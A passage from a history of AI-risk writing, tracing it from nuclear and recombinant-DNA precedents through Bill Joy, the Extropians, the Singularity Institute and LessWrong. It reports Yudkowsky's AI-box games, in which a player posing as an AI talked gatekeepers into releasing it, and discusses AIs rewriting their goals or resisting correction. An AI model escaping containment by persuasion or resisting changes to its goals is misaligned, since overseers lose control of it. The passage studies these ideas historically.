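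Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, told this story to readers of *Wired* magazine to show how scientists press on despite known dangers. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that a revised calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure is hard to trace. The 1946 report compares gains with losses but gives no probability, and Clark (2001), in *Re*, a message to the transhumanist Extropians mailing list, had heard the same number but could not remember where. Transhumanists were discussing the episode by 2001, when some of them were already writing about AI.

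The calculation is a limited precedent for AI because nobody has comparable equations for a machine that escapes human control. The physicists knew what would have to happen for the atmosphere to burn, so they could exaggerate each quantity and still get a reassuring answer.

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd tried to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons years before anyone had built one. People had cited him as proof that early action can work, and MIRI had the researcher Katja Grace check whether the story was true and what it might teach about AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her case study, Szilárd's predictions were very good. He foresaw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

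Szilárd's actions had more doubtful results. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, and the British War Office had accepted the patent by 1936, according to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace pointed out to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, that a patent normally makes an invention more public. She could not establish whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that the patent did neither. He had more success persuading colleagues to withhold sensitive results, but their restraint largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons that fission releases, after which several powers started weapons programmes.

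Szilárd also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter, dated 2 August 1939, with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace, however, found that it led to an advisory committee on uranium, which does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. She thought Szilárd's efforts had probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. MIRI warned that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions. If they are right, Szilárd foresaw the danger, but his case is weak evidence that such foresight is useful.

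MIRI published the summary in October 2015, when seven of the eight first-wave books were already out, so the study cannot have influenced those seven. Grace's April 2014 interview is evidence that people working on AI risk were looking for precedents by then, but not that a precedent prompted anyone to write a book.

Szilárd and Einstein also had an advantage that writers on AI risk lack. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that they told Roosevelt in detail which materials would undergo fission, how this would lead to an explosion, and what American institutions should do. Someone who warns about superintelligence cannot easily do the same, because if a person can describe exactly how a machine would wipe out humanity, the plan did not take superhuman intelligence to devise. This is a fair point, but it could be used to excuse an unfounded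 warning as easily as a sound one.

After Hiroshima, physicists began to organise. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later its editors put a Doomsday Clock on the cover to show how close they thought disaster was. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have met since 1957 to discuss arms control.

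Joy took from this movement the ideas that humanity could end itself and that scientists are responsible for what follows from their discoveries. He proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as an extension of its work with Pugwash, which he thought had started about 15 years too late. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) similarly counts Pugwash and the Doomsday Clock among the key moments that linked the study of existential risk with scientists.

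Joy also acknowledged that the new technologies differed from nuclear weapons, and he thought the situation in 1945 had been simpler. A nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information. Governments could keep the military research in national laboratories, and other countries could measure the radioactivity from atomic tests. But companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody could separate their military uses from their commercial ones.

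Another difference bears on the timing of the books. Most of the physicists' organising came after the bomb had destroyed two cities, when nobody could dismiss it as science fiction. Writers on AI risk had to make their case without any such demonstration.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists seemed to offer a better model, because they had stopped before anyone was hurt. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), other scientists worried about the hazards of such combinations, called recombinant DNA, and in 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking researchers to halt the work until they understood the dangers better. The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium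 in molecular biology.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to lift the moratorium. They recommended that research resume with physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. A year later the US National Institutes of Health made containment a condition of funding, which gave the recommendations some force.

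The Asilomar precedent entered discussions of AI risk partly through nanotechnology. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar, to draft guidelines for developing the technology safely, explicitly following Asilomar's model. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the programme for a meeting in May 2000, claimed that the guidelines for biotechnology "have served well" and that nanotechnology might need the same. The programme also listed a session on runaway AI. AI researchers later met at Asilomar itself, for a panel of their main American association in 2009 and another meeting in 2017.

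Grace also studied Asilomar for MIRI, whose *New report* (2015) gives her conclusion that the dangers behind the conference were fairly immediate but turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The conference appears to have improved general laboratory safety. It is a slightly awkward precedent for AI, though. Researchers did agree to stop, but only for a short time and over a hazard they could test for and already knew how to contain, whereas superintelligence in 2012 was a distant hazard that nobody knew how to test for or contain.

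Berg credited Asilomar's success to its narrow agenda, which covered plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* adds other conditions that make such restraint more likely, including obvious risks, a small field, and a government that seems ready to step in. It finds only six cases that are even somewhat similar to AI, including Szilárd's and Asilomar. When the first books on AI risk appeared, the risks were not obvious to most AI researchers and no government was threatening to regulate the field, so there was little reason to expect another Asilomar.

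Critics object instead that the organisers kept the public out. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one participant recalls that he was one of only four non-scientists taking part. His task was to tell the scientists how severe the legal penalties would be if a dangerous organism escaped. Nobody asked the public whether it wanted genetic engineering, or on what terms. Blue and Hogan cite Ben Hurlbut's view that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong, because people who stand to profit from a technology should not be the only ones to shape it. Berg and his colleagues considered avoiding strict regulation a success, but the critics see that as part of the problem.

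Berg could reply that participants in a conference on every social question about genetics would not have agreed on anything. But many of the original organisers met again in 2000, and the participants at that meeting decided that the Asilomar model no longer suited the times. Arguments over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not satisfy the public, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Commercial interests in AI were even larger by the time AI researchers met at Asilomar.

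### Nanotechnology and Bill Joy

Nanotechnology matters most to this history because the same people took part in the debates about it and about AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They might make cheap solar cells and cure diseases, but they might also escape human control. If nothing stops it, a machine that copies itself every hour will have more than 16 million descendants after a day. Drexler feared that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People called this the grey goo problem.

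Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in the year his book appeared. According to the institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, its purpose was to secure the benefits of powerful new technologies while avoiding accidents and misuse. It began this work before any assemblers existed, and none exist today. Foresight's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) invited people to explore what they could know about a future in which machines had surpassed people, and to influence that future through its "initial conditions". Foresight thus disagreed with Lukasiewicz and Vinge, who had argued that nobody could predict what would happen after that point. Later research on AI safety rested on very similar reasoning, and some of the researchers had attended Foresight's meetings.

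Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and mostly remembered the benefits it described. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, who told him that people would soon merge with intelligent robots. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage about machines taking over decisions because they made better ones, until people depended on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy found the argument persuasive and then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. In 1970, Minsky had reportedly made the same point about turning machines off.

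In his essay, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A bomb explodes only once, but robots, organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves. Making them would take knowledge rather than rare materials or large factories, so a small group could do enormous damage. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, and thought one such robot would be only a small step from a robot species.

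Joy then considered what people could do about the danger. They could leave the Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and it might follow those who left. They could build defences, such as the kind of immune system for the biosphere that Drexler had proposed, but Joy thought this might itself attack the biosphere. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant giving up research that was too dangerous. His main precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons.

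John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who worked at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear reactor in every home, and that protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours had prevented it. Consumer boycotts had done something similar to genetically modified food in the year before their reply. They argued that Joy had left such forces out and had counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

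In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid argued that robots were no threat partly because they could not learn in any significant way, which has aged badly. Their point about society is better, but it does not really count against warnings. They noted that Malthus, who warned of starvation, and H. G. Wells, who warned of technology crushing society, had both helped to prevent what they predicted. If society avoids disasters because people like Joy warn of them, people need to keep giving such warnings.

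The Foresight Institute took the critics' side on relinquishment. In a notice, it praised a rebuttal by the journalist Virginia Postrel and regretted that she would not get a tenth of the media coverage Joy had. But it also invited Joy to its May 2000 meeting, and its *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists him in its photographs along with Drexler.

For the session on runaway AI, the AI developer Peter Voss asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 30 years. He wrote that such a machine could redesign itself and reprogram its main goals, and that it was hard to see how people could contain or outsmart it. Josh Hall's session was about giving machines a moral sense. He thought very intelligent machines would find loopholes in any rules people gave them, much as companies do with tax law.

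Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, finished a version of his plan for building an AI just before this Foresight Institute meeting. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the explanation that it was "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering". Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, a message to the Extropians list, expected him to attend. Ten weeks after the meeting, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. KurzweilAI (2003) listed both him and Drexler as speakers at Foresight's annual gathering.

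In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk at Foresight's gathering about how things could go horribly wrong, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015). Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the people who did most to establish AI risk as a subject, had therefore both spoken to an audience of nanotechnologists years before either had a large readership for AI risk. Foresight gave them listeners who were used to taking distant technologies seriously. This does not prove that they got their arguments there, and Yudkowsky clearly arrived with his own.

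Later books on AI risk relied much more on Good's argument than on the idea of self-replication behind grey goo. Joy conflated machines that copy themselves with machines that make better ones. People might find a way to control a robot that copies itself without becoming cleverer, as they do with pests. Good's machine would be dangerous even if there were only one, because people could not outthink it. Joy hardly discussed that possibility.

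Joy, a leading technologist, warned in a popular magazine that intelligent machines might replace the human species. His essay got a great deal of attention, but the first wave of books on AI risk didn't begin for another twelve years, so publicity and an eminent author were evidently not enough to start it.

### Books on human extinction

Joy took one of his risk estimates from the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more in *The End of the World* (1996). Joy did not mention that the estimate was for the next five centuries. Leslie's long list of dangers included disasters involving computers, but AI was a small part of his book.

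Leslie was better known for defending the doomsday argument, which he credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the total will reach either 200 billion, if humanity has a short future, or 200 trillion, if it has a long one. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives would have a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion in the short future, and a 1 in 2,000 chance in the long one. On this reasoning, anyone who began by giving the short future a probability of 10 per cent should raise it to about 99 per cent.

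The argument is only a reason to revise estimates that people already have, as Joy's note on Leslie explains. It does not identify any danger. Many philosophers also deny that people should think of themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever live. But the argument made extinction a respectable puzzle in probability. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) begins its account of modern research on existential risk with a 1999 article in *Mind* in which Bostrom, then a doctoral student, defended the argument. Bostrom, one of the main first-wave authors, thus came to extinction through this argument as well as through AI.

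Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003). He worried most about engineered viruses and other technologies that would let a few people do great harm. He placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe", which shows that even a scientist who took extinction seriously gave little weight to superintelligence. He evidently took AI more seriously later, when he helped to found a research centre at Cambridge that studied it along with other risks.

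Richard Posner, an American federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in *Catastrophe* (2004). He mentioned superintelligent robots but chose asteroids, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism to examine in detail. So between 1996 and 2004 three established authors published books on catastrophe or extinction, and none of them made AI a central topic. Publishers were evidently willing to take such books, but they lacked an author who thought AI deserved one.

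### Theories of risk that few used

Some well-known theories of technological danger had much less influence on writing about AI risk. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too fast for people to intervene. Ulrich Beck's *Risk Society* (1986) was about the dangers that modern industry produces, who gets to define them, and who has to live with them. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, so people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones.

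Joy's essay draws on Nietzsche, Thoreau, the Dalai Lama and a Woody Allen film, but not on Perrow, Beck or Jonas. His claim that changes to a complex system "will cascade in ways that are difficult to predict" is close to Perrow's thinking, and his case for relinquishment closely resembles Jonas's, but he seems to have reached both ideas by himself.

Perrow's theory may have looked irrelevant because it concerns failures that nobody intends, whereas writers on AI risk mostly imagined a machine that works very well but pursues the wrong goal. Beck's questions were harder to dismiss. Brown and Duguid raised similar questions in 2000, and critics of Asilomar did so repeatedly, but early writers on AI risk usually asked how to control a machine and rarely asked who should decide whether to build it. Jonas is the most surprising omission, since he had already made an ethical case for putting human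 survival first.

### Two histories of the idea of extinction

Historians disagree about how people came to see human extinction as a risk. In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan presents it as a discovery of the Enlightenment, when thinkers realised that the universe might contain no other minds and that nothing guaranteed human survival, so people would have to secure it themselves. Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), puts more weight on the specific ways humanity could die out. Torres argues that Christian belief had long made extinction almost unthinkable, and that attitudes changed when scientists identified new threats, such as the eventual cooling of the universe and, a century later, the hydrogen bomb. Torres dates the fear that future technologies will pose even greater threats to around 2000.

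If Moynihan is right, the idea of extinction was already about two centuries old, so it does little to explain why books on AI risk appeared when they did. Torres's account fits the dates better, since Leslie, Joy and Rees all wrote within seven years of one another. Neither historian is neutral. Harper describes Moynihan as the informal in-house historian of Bostrom's institute. Torres has become one of the field's harshest critics, and Harper calls one of Torres's attacks on Bostrom "rather hyperbolic".

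Harper's own objection is that Moynihan leaves out eugenics. Many British scientists of the 1920s and 1930s, including J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley, feared that humanity would decline or destroy itself unless it controlled its breeding. Harper argues that eugenics has come back among present-day researchers under new names, such as "bioenhancement" and "transhumanism", though he does not regard these researchers as villains. A shared fear of extinction would by itself be weak evidence that eugenics had returned, but Huxley is a more direct connection. In the 1950s he popularised the word "transhumanism" for the hope that people could transcend their present nature, and transhumanists on the Extropians list were among the first to discuss AI risk with one another regularly.

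## Mailing lists, transhumanists and the Singularity Institute

Many transhumanists, who hoped to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology, met in the 1990s on the Extropians mailing list. The British philosopher Max More and a fellow student at the University of Southern California had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the list followed in 1991. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist politics, Bell and Taillandier (2024) credit this circle with bringing together people who had been organising separately around space travel, nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The Extropians were also strongly libertarian. Most of them wanted private companies to take over policing, money and national defence, so they were unlikely to ask for limits on a new technology.

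Still, a message to the list could get a reply within the hour, whereas readers of the journals that published Good's papers on ultraintelligent machines did not reply. Members could raise odd subjects without a professor's permission. They did not have to satisfy a referee either, which probably made their arguments longer and looser than they would have been in a journal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the first version of an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17. According to Timelines Wiki, he posted a plan for reaching the singularity to the Extropians and two other lists on 1 January 2000. Five weeks later, the first message appeared on a new list called SL4. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how strange people find an idea about the future. He wrote that an idea one level above what people are used to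 makes them enthusiastic, but one four levels above "can get you burned at the stake" (quoted in *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the Singularity Institute's accounts). SL4 was for people who were no longer shocked by superintelligence. They could argue about details without first debating whether the subject was absurd, but a list like this also tends to lose the people who would have said it was.

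One question was whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. Vinge had asserted in 1993 that a much faster mind would talk its way out. In March 2002 Yudkowsky tested this in a game with a volunteer. He played the AI, and the volunteer played a gatekeeper who could refuse to release it. The gatekeeper let him out, and so did two others, in July 2002 and August 2005. He then lost two games, as he reported in a 2008 essay, "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" Five games are weak evidence, and no gatekeeper was guarding a real AI. But the three releases are a reason to doubt anyone who is certain they could refuse, because these gatekeepers faced only another human being.

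### From building a superintelligence to making one safe

In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Stoeckel and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met through the Extropians. Until 2006, its stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed to remain beneficial to humanity, so safety was part of the aim from the beginning. But the institute meant to build this AI itself, and soon. In 2002 it told donors that the singularity was the most effective way to do good with a given amount of money, and asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" (reproduced in Gleiberman 2023, *Effective Altruism*, University of Antwerp working paper).

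The institute's main early publication, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was a long technical document that described the design features that would make an AI benevolent and analysed how its psychology would differ from a person's. Yudkowsky argued that people resent being given orders because they have evolved interests of their own, while an AI would resent them only if its design made it do so. Making an AI safe was therefore mainly a matter of getting its goals right rather than restraining it. This separated the clever slave who wants his freedom from the bottle factory that does exactly what it was told, two cases that Wiener had conflated in 1960.

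Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to get the goals right at the first attempt, so he proposed that the machine should treat its goals as an imperfect description of what its programmers meant. If they tried to change its goals, it would take this as information about its own mistakes and would have no reason to resist. This is a more promising approach to the problem of switching a machine off than Good's hope that it would be docile, although the proposal was a description in words and far from a working program.

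Yudkowsky still intended to build AI quickly, and in July 2001 the institute began developing a programming language for it, called Flare. He changed his mind late in 2002, by his own account in Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Looking back at the AI he had proposed in 1997, he concluded that it would have been lethal if it had worked at all. He had argued carefully for continuing "at full speed" despite the chance of a fundamental mistake, but he now saw that good arguments for taking a risk do not reduce it. He decided not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He added that people building AGI thought less of anyone who admitted to not being ready to write code, and that he had done the same.

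Yudkowsky was recalling this six years later and had an interest in how the story sounds, but his account fits with the institute's cancellation of Flare in 2003. Timelines Wiki also says that between 2000 and 2003 he realised a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He needed no new experiment or faster computer to reach this idea. It is the main idea of the orthogonality thesis, which Good had approached without stating.

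Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss something important, and would also take longer than others took to build the first powerful machine. Another commenter replied that there is no point in winning a race to a bad outcome. That reply works only if other teams make no progress while the cautious team delays, and Legg's point was that they would not wait.

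The institute's next important document was about what a safe machine should aim for. Good had wanted machines to serve human beings but had said little about what this meant. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which appeared in about May 2004, Yudkowsky started from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. If someone asked for box A because they thought it contained a diamond, a helper who knew the diamond was in box B would hand over box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence do the same for humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act only where those wishes agreed.

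The proposal avoids having a few programmers write their own values into a machine that might last for ever, but it has serious difficulties. People's wishes might not converge even after much thought, and then the machine would have little to do. If they did converge, the result might be something no one alive would accept. The phrase "more like the people they wished to be" also needs an exact definition before a machine can calculate it. Yudkowsky had described a goal but had given no method for installing it.

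The institute changed its aim more slowly than he did. In 2007 its mission became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and that September it made Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build AGI, its director of research. In 2008 it helped to start his AGI project, OpenCog. The mission first mentioned developing theory and fostering a research community in 2010. The 2013 version still allowed the institute, as a last resort, to build "a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". The founders had not given up on superintelligence, but they had decided that the safety problem came first and was much harder than they had thought.

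### Kurzweil's readers

Few people outside these lists had heard of the singularity until Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential progress of computing to predict a singularity in about 2045, when people would have merged with their machines. He also discussed dangers, but most readers saw him as an optimist, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* contrasts his "very positive view" with Bill Joy's alarm.

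The institute made use of this interest by holding the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, together with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, an investor who had made his fortune with PayPal. Six more followed, in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the event brought in more than it cost. *SIAI* lists coverage in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *Time*, which brought a new kind of audience to a subject that had been discussed mainly on mailing lists.

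But Kurzweil's readers were not necessarily looking for warnings. In 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that shared the word "singularity": Kurzweil's steady acceleration, Vinge's point beyond which nobody can predict, and Good's intelligence explosion. They do not fit together well. If progress follows a smooth curve, people can forecast it and adapt, and if they merge with the machines, there is no separate party to lose control to. If Good was right, people can't count on either, because a machine that improves itself could pull ahead quickly and by itself. A writer on AI risk therefore had to persuade these readers that the event Kurzweil had taught them to look forward to would not automatically go well and might kill them.

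It is hard to say how much the book helped the institute. Donations rose noticeably from 2006, the year after it came out, but according to the accounts the increase came from a few rich individuals, not from many new readers. The community also predated the book, as the Extropians list had been running for 14 years by 2005 and SL4 for five.

Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced in December 2012 that it was buying the Summit, and the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) announced on 30 January 2013 that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It chose a bland name partly because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". When the new website opened soon afterwards, MIRI described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

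The researchers' complaint is some of the more direct evidence that respectability mattered, although it comes from the institute's summary of its own market research. It also shows that the problem was unsolved when the first books appeared. Miller's *Singularity Rising* went on sale two days after the last Summit the institute ran.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract them. He thought most people reasoned badly about AI because they reasoned badly in general, so teaching them to think better had to come first. The planned book turned into blog posts. The economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors of judgement, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it at great length. In February 2009 he founded LessWrong, where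 readers could publish their own posts, and that April he finished the "Sequences", hundreds of essays on subjects from probability theory to AI.

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated Good's intelligence explosion on *Overcoming Bias*, the kind of argument that had been missing since the 1960s. Hanson thought that ability comes from a great many separate improvements, which firms buy, sell and copy from one another. He therefore expected many machines to advance together, as whole economies had done after the invention of farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought that a single machine could get far ahead of everyone else, because each improvement to its own design would make it better at finding the next one. He pointed out that human brains are built much like those of other apes, yet people can do far more.

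The debate concerned gaps in Good's argument, such as whether one machine could outdo a large organisation and whether the improvements would keep coming. Neither man convinced the other, but unlike Samuel and Wiener, they answered each other within days, and readers joined in.

Many participants in the institute's visiting fellows programme, which began in 2009, had first heard of it on LessWrong. Surveys later found that at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had come to it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010. The ideas also started to reach the AI field. In December 2009, the third edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI for the first time.

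A newcomer would still have had trouble finding out what the argument was. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked at the institute in June 2010 because GiveWell's followers kept asking about it. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) says that its writer knew about the issue only from the two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. Goertzel, who had far better access, attacked the claim that anyone who built AGI without a proven safe design would almost certainly destroy humanity in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for this claim, so he had to construct one himself to criticise it.

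In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, posted a long list of objections to the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). A reply posted under it conceded that the objections were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". The first book of the first wave went on sale five months later.

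This suggests a more specific role for the community than supporting authors. By 2012 it had produced most of the arguments and attracted thousands of people who wanted to discuss them, but it had published the arguments as blog posts that each assumed readers knew the others. Outsiders could not easily join the discussion without a book, though members who had followed it for years had little need of one. The institute was also trying to provide such a book, and in February 2013 it published *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a short work by its director, Luke Muehlhauser, which could reasonably count as a ninth title in the first wave.

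### Who paid

The Singularity Institute had only four full-time employees in February 2011, according to GiveWell's notes of a meeting that month (GiveWell, 2011). Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, a chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

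| Donor | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | December 2005 to February 2006 | Matched other gifts up to $100,000 |
| Thiel | 2007 | $125,000 |
| Thiel | Year to February 2011 | $250,000 |
| Tallinn and Edwin Evans | December 2010 to January 2011 | Matched other gifts up to $125,000 |

In 2007 two donors besides Thiel made large gifts to the institute: Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. *SIAI* describes its author's surprise at how much the institute relied on a few large donors, when he or she had expected many small ones. The institute's reserves would not have covered a year's spending. In 2009 it reported the theft of $118,803, nearly a quarter of its annual spending two years later.

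Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, became the other main donor of this period. Fortune (2020) traces his concern about superhuman AI to his early investment in DeepMind. This is doubtful because DeepMind was founded only in 2010, and he was already matching gifts to the institute that December. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in all and Tallinn with $1,631,447, including matching funds his gifts attracted. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money does the most good, gave much larger sums, but not until after 2015.

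Without Thiel's gifts, it seems the institute would have had to shrink a good deal or close. But the gifts do not explain the books very well. Most of the money went on salaries, fellows and running the Summits, and the institute paid for only one of the eight main first-wave titles, Armstrong's. The donors kept a discussion going long enough for people with other employers to write about it, including Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford dates from 2005.

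### Transhumanism under another name?

Several critics think this history discredits the subject. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat transhumanism, Extropianism, LessWrong's rationalism and effective altruism as parts of one bundle of ideologies, which they trace to the eugenics movement. Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that the study of existential risk is mainly meant to preserve the human species so that it can turn itself into something else.

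The AI safety community came largely out of transhumanism. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both on the Extropians list, and the Singularity Institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. Timelines Wiki describes a close connection with transhumanism throughout the period from 2000 to 2012. The community's arguments owe less to transhumanism. Wiener's worry about the purposes people give to machines and Good's intelligence explosion were both in print more than 20 years before *Extropy* existed, and neither depends on wanting to live for ever or to leave the planet.

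Gleiberman makes the stronger claim that the concern with safety was a tactic. On her account, transhumanists switched from optimistic talk to talk of the risks of new technologies, while still promoting them, because admitting a project's flaws in advance protects it from attack. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised others to stress safety and fairness if they wanted public support. The clause about building a superintelligence in the institute's 2013 mission also supports her claim.

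Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Hughes was not writing for the institute, and predicting that AI would kill everyone was an unlikely way for Yudkowsky to try to look respectable. Goertzel, who shared most of the institute's hopes for the future, thought the prediction was groundless and argued against it. Transhumanists' concern for safety can also be explained without treating it as a disguise. Gleiberman herself describes Bostrom's 2003 argument that if the future could contain an immense number of happy people, reaching it sooner is worth a great deal, but reaching it at all is worth far more. Someone who sincerely believed this would put safety ahead of speed.

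Historians of the movement describe it as less unified than the critics do. Taillandier had already written a chapter, listed in her University of Cambridge profile, about transhumanists' move "from boundless expansion to existential threat", a phrase she also used as its title. Bell and Taillandier begin with British socialists of the 1920s, who wanted to abolish capitalism, and end with the Extropians, who favoured free markets and opposed state control. Bostrom and others founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 partly to get away from the Extropians' politics. Existential risk widened the split because Bostrom argued, contrary to the Extropians' views, that markets would not pay for protection against it and that states would have to cooperate, if necessary by overriding one another's sovereignty. On this account, transhumanists disagreed about AI risk, and concern about it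 led some of them towards the sort of regulation their movement had been set up to escape.

Bell and Taillandier find that all these groups gave scientific or economic elites a leading role in deciding humanity's future. Critics of Asilomar had made the same complaint about biologists. The criticism is fair, because this community discussed everyone's future on mailing lists that very few people read. Grba adds an ugly example of what members could post on those lists, a 1996 email in which Bostrom used a racist slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised for it in 2023, but Grba objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence.

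Such facts are good reasons to be careful about whose values a superintelligence would serve and about trusting the community's judgement, but they give no reason to think that people could control a superintelligence. The origin of an argument does not determine whether it is true, though it may affect which parts deserve a second look. One such part is the definition of existential risk, which counts the loss of humanity's future prospects as a catastrophe along with extinction. A reader who does not want a posthuman future in space can reject most of what transhumanists include in those prospects and still object to AI causing human extinction.

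Grba also challenges the argument itself, writing that software designed to pursue a given goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Omohundro and Bostrom treated power only as a means to other goals. A critic has to find the mistake in that reasoning, regardless of which mailing list its supporters once belonged to.

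## How university philosophers took up the subject

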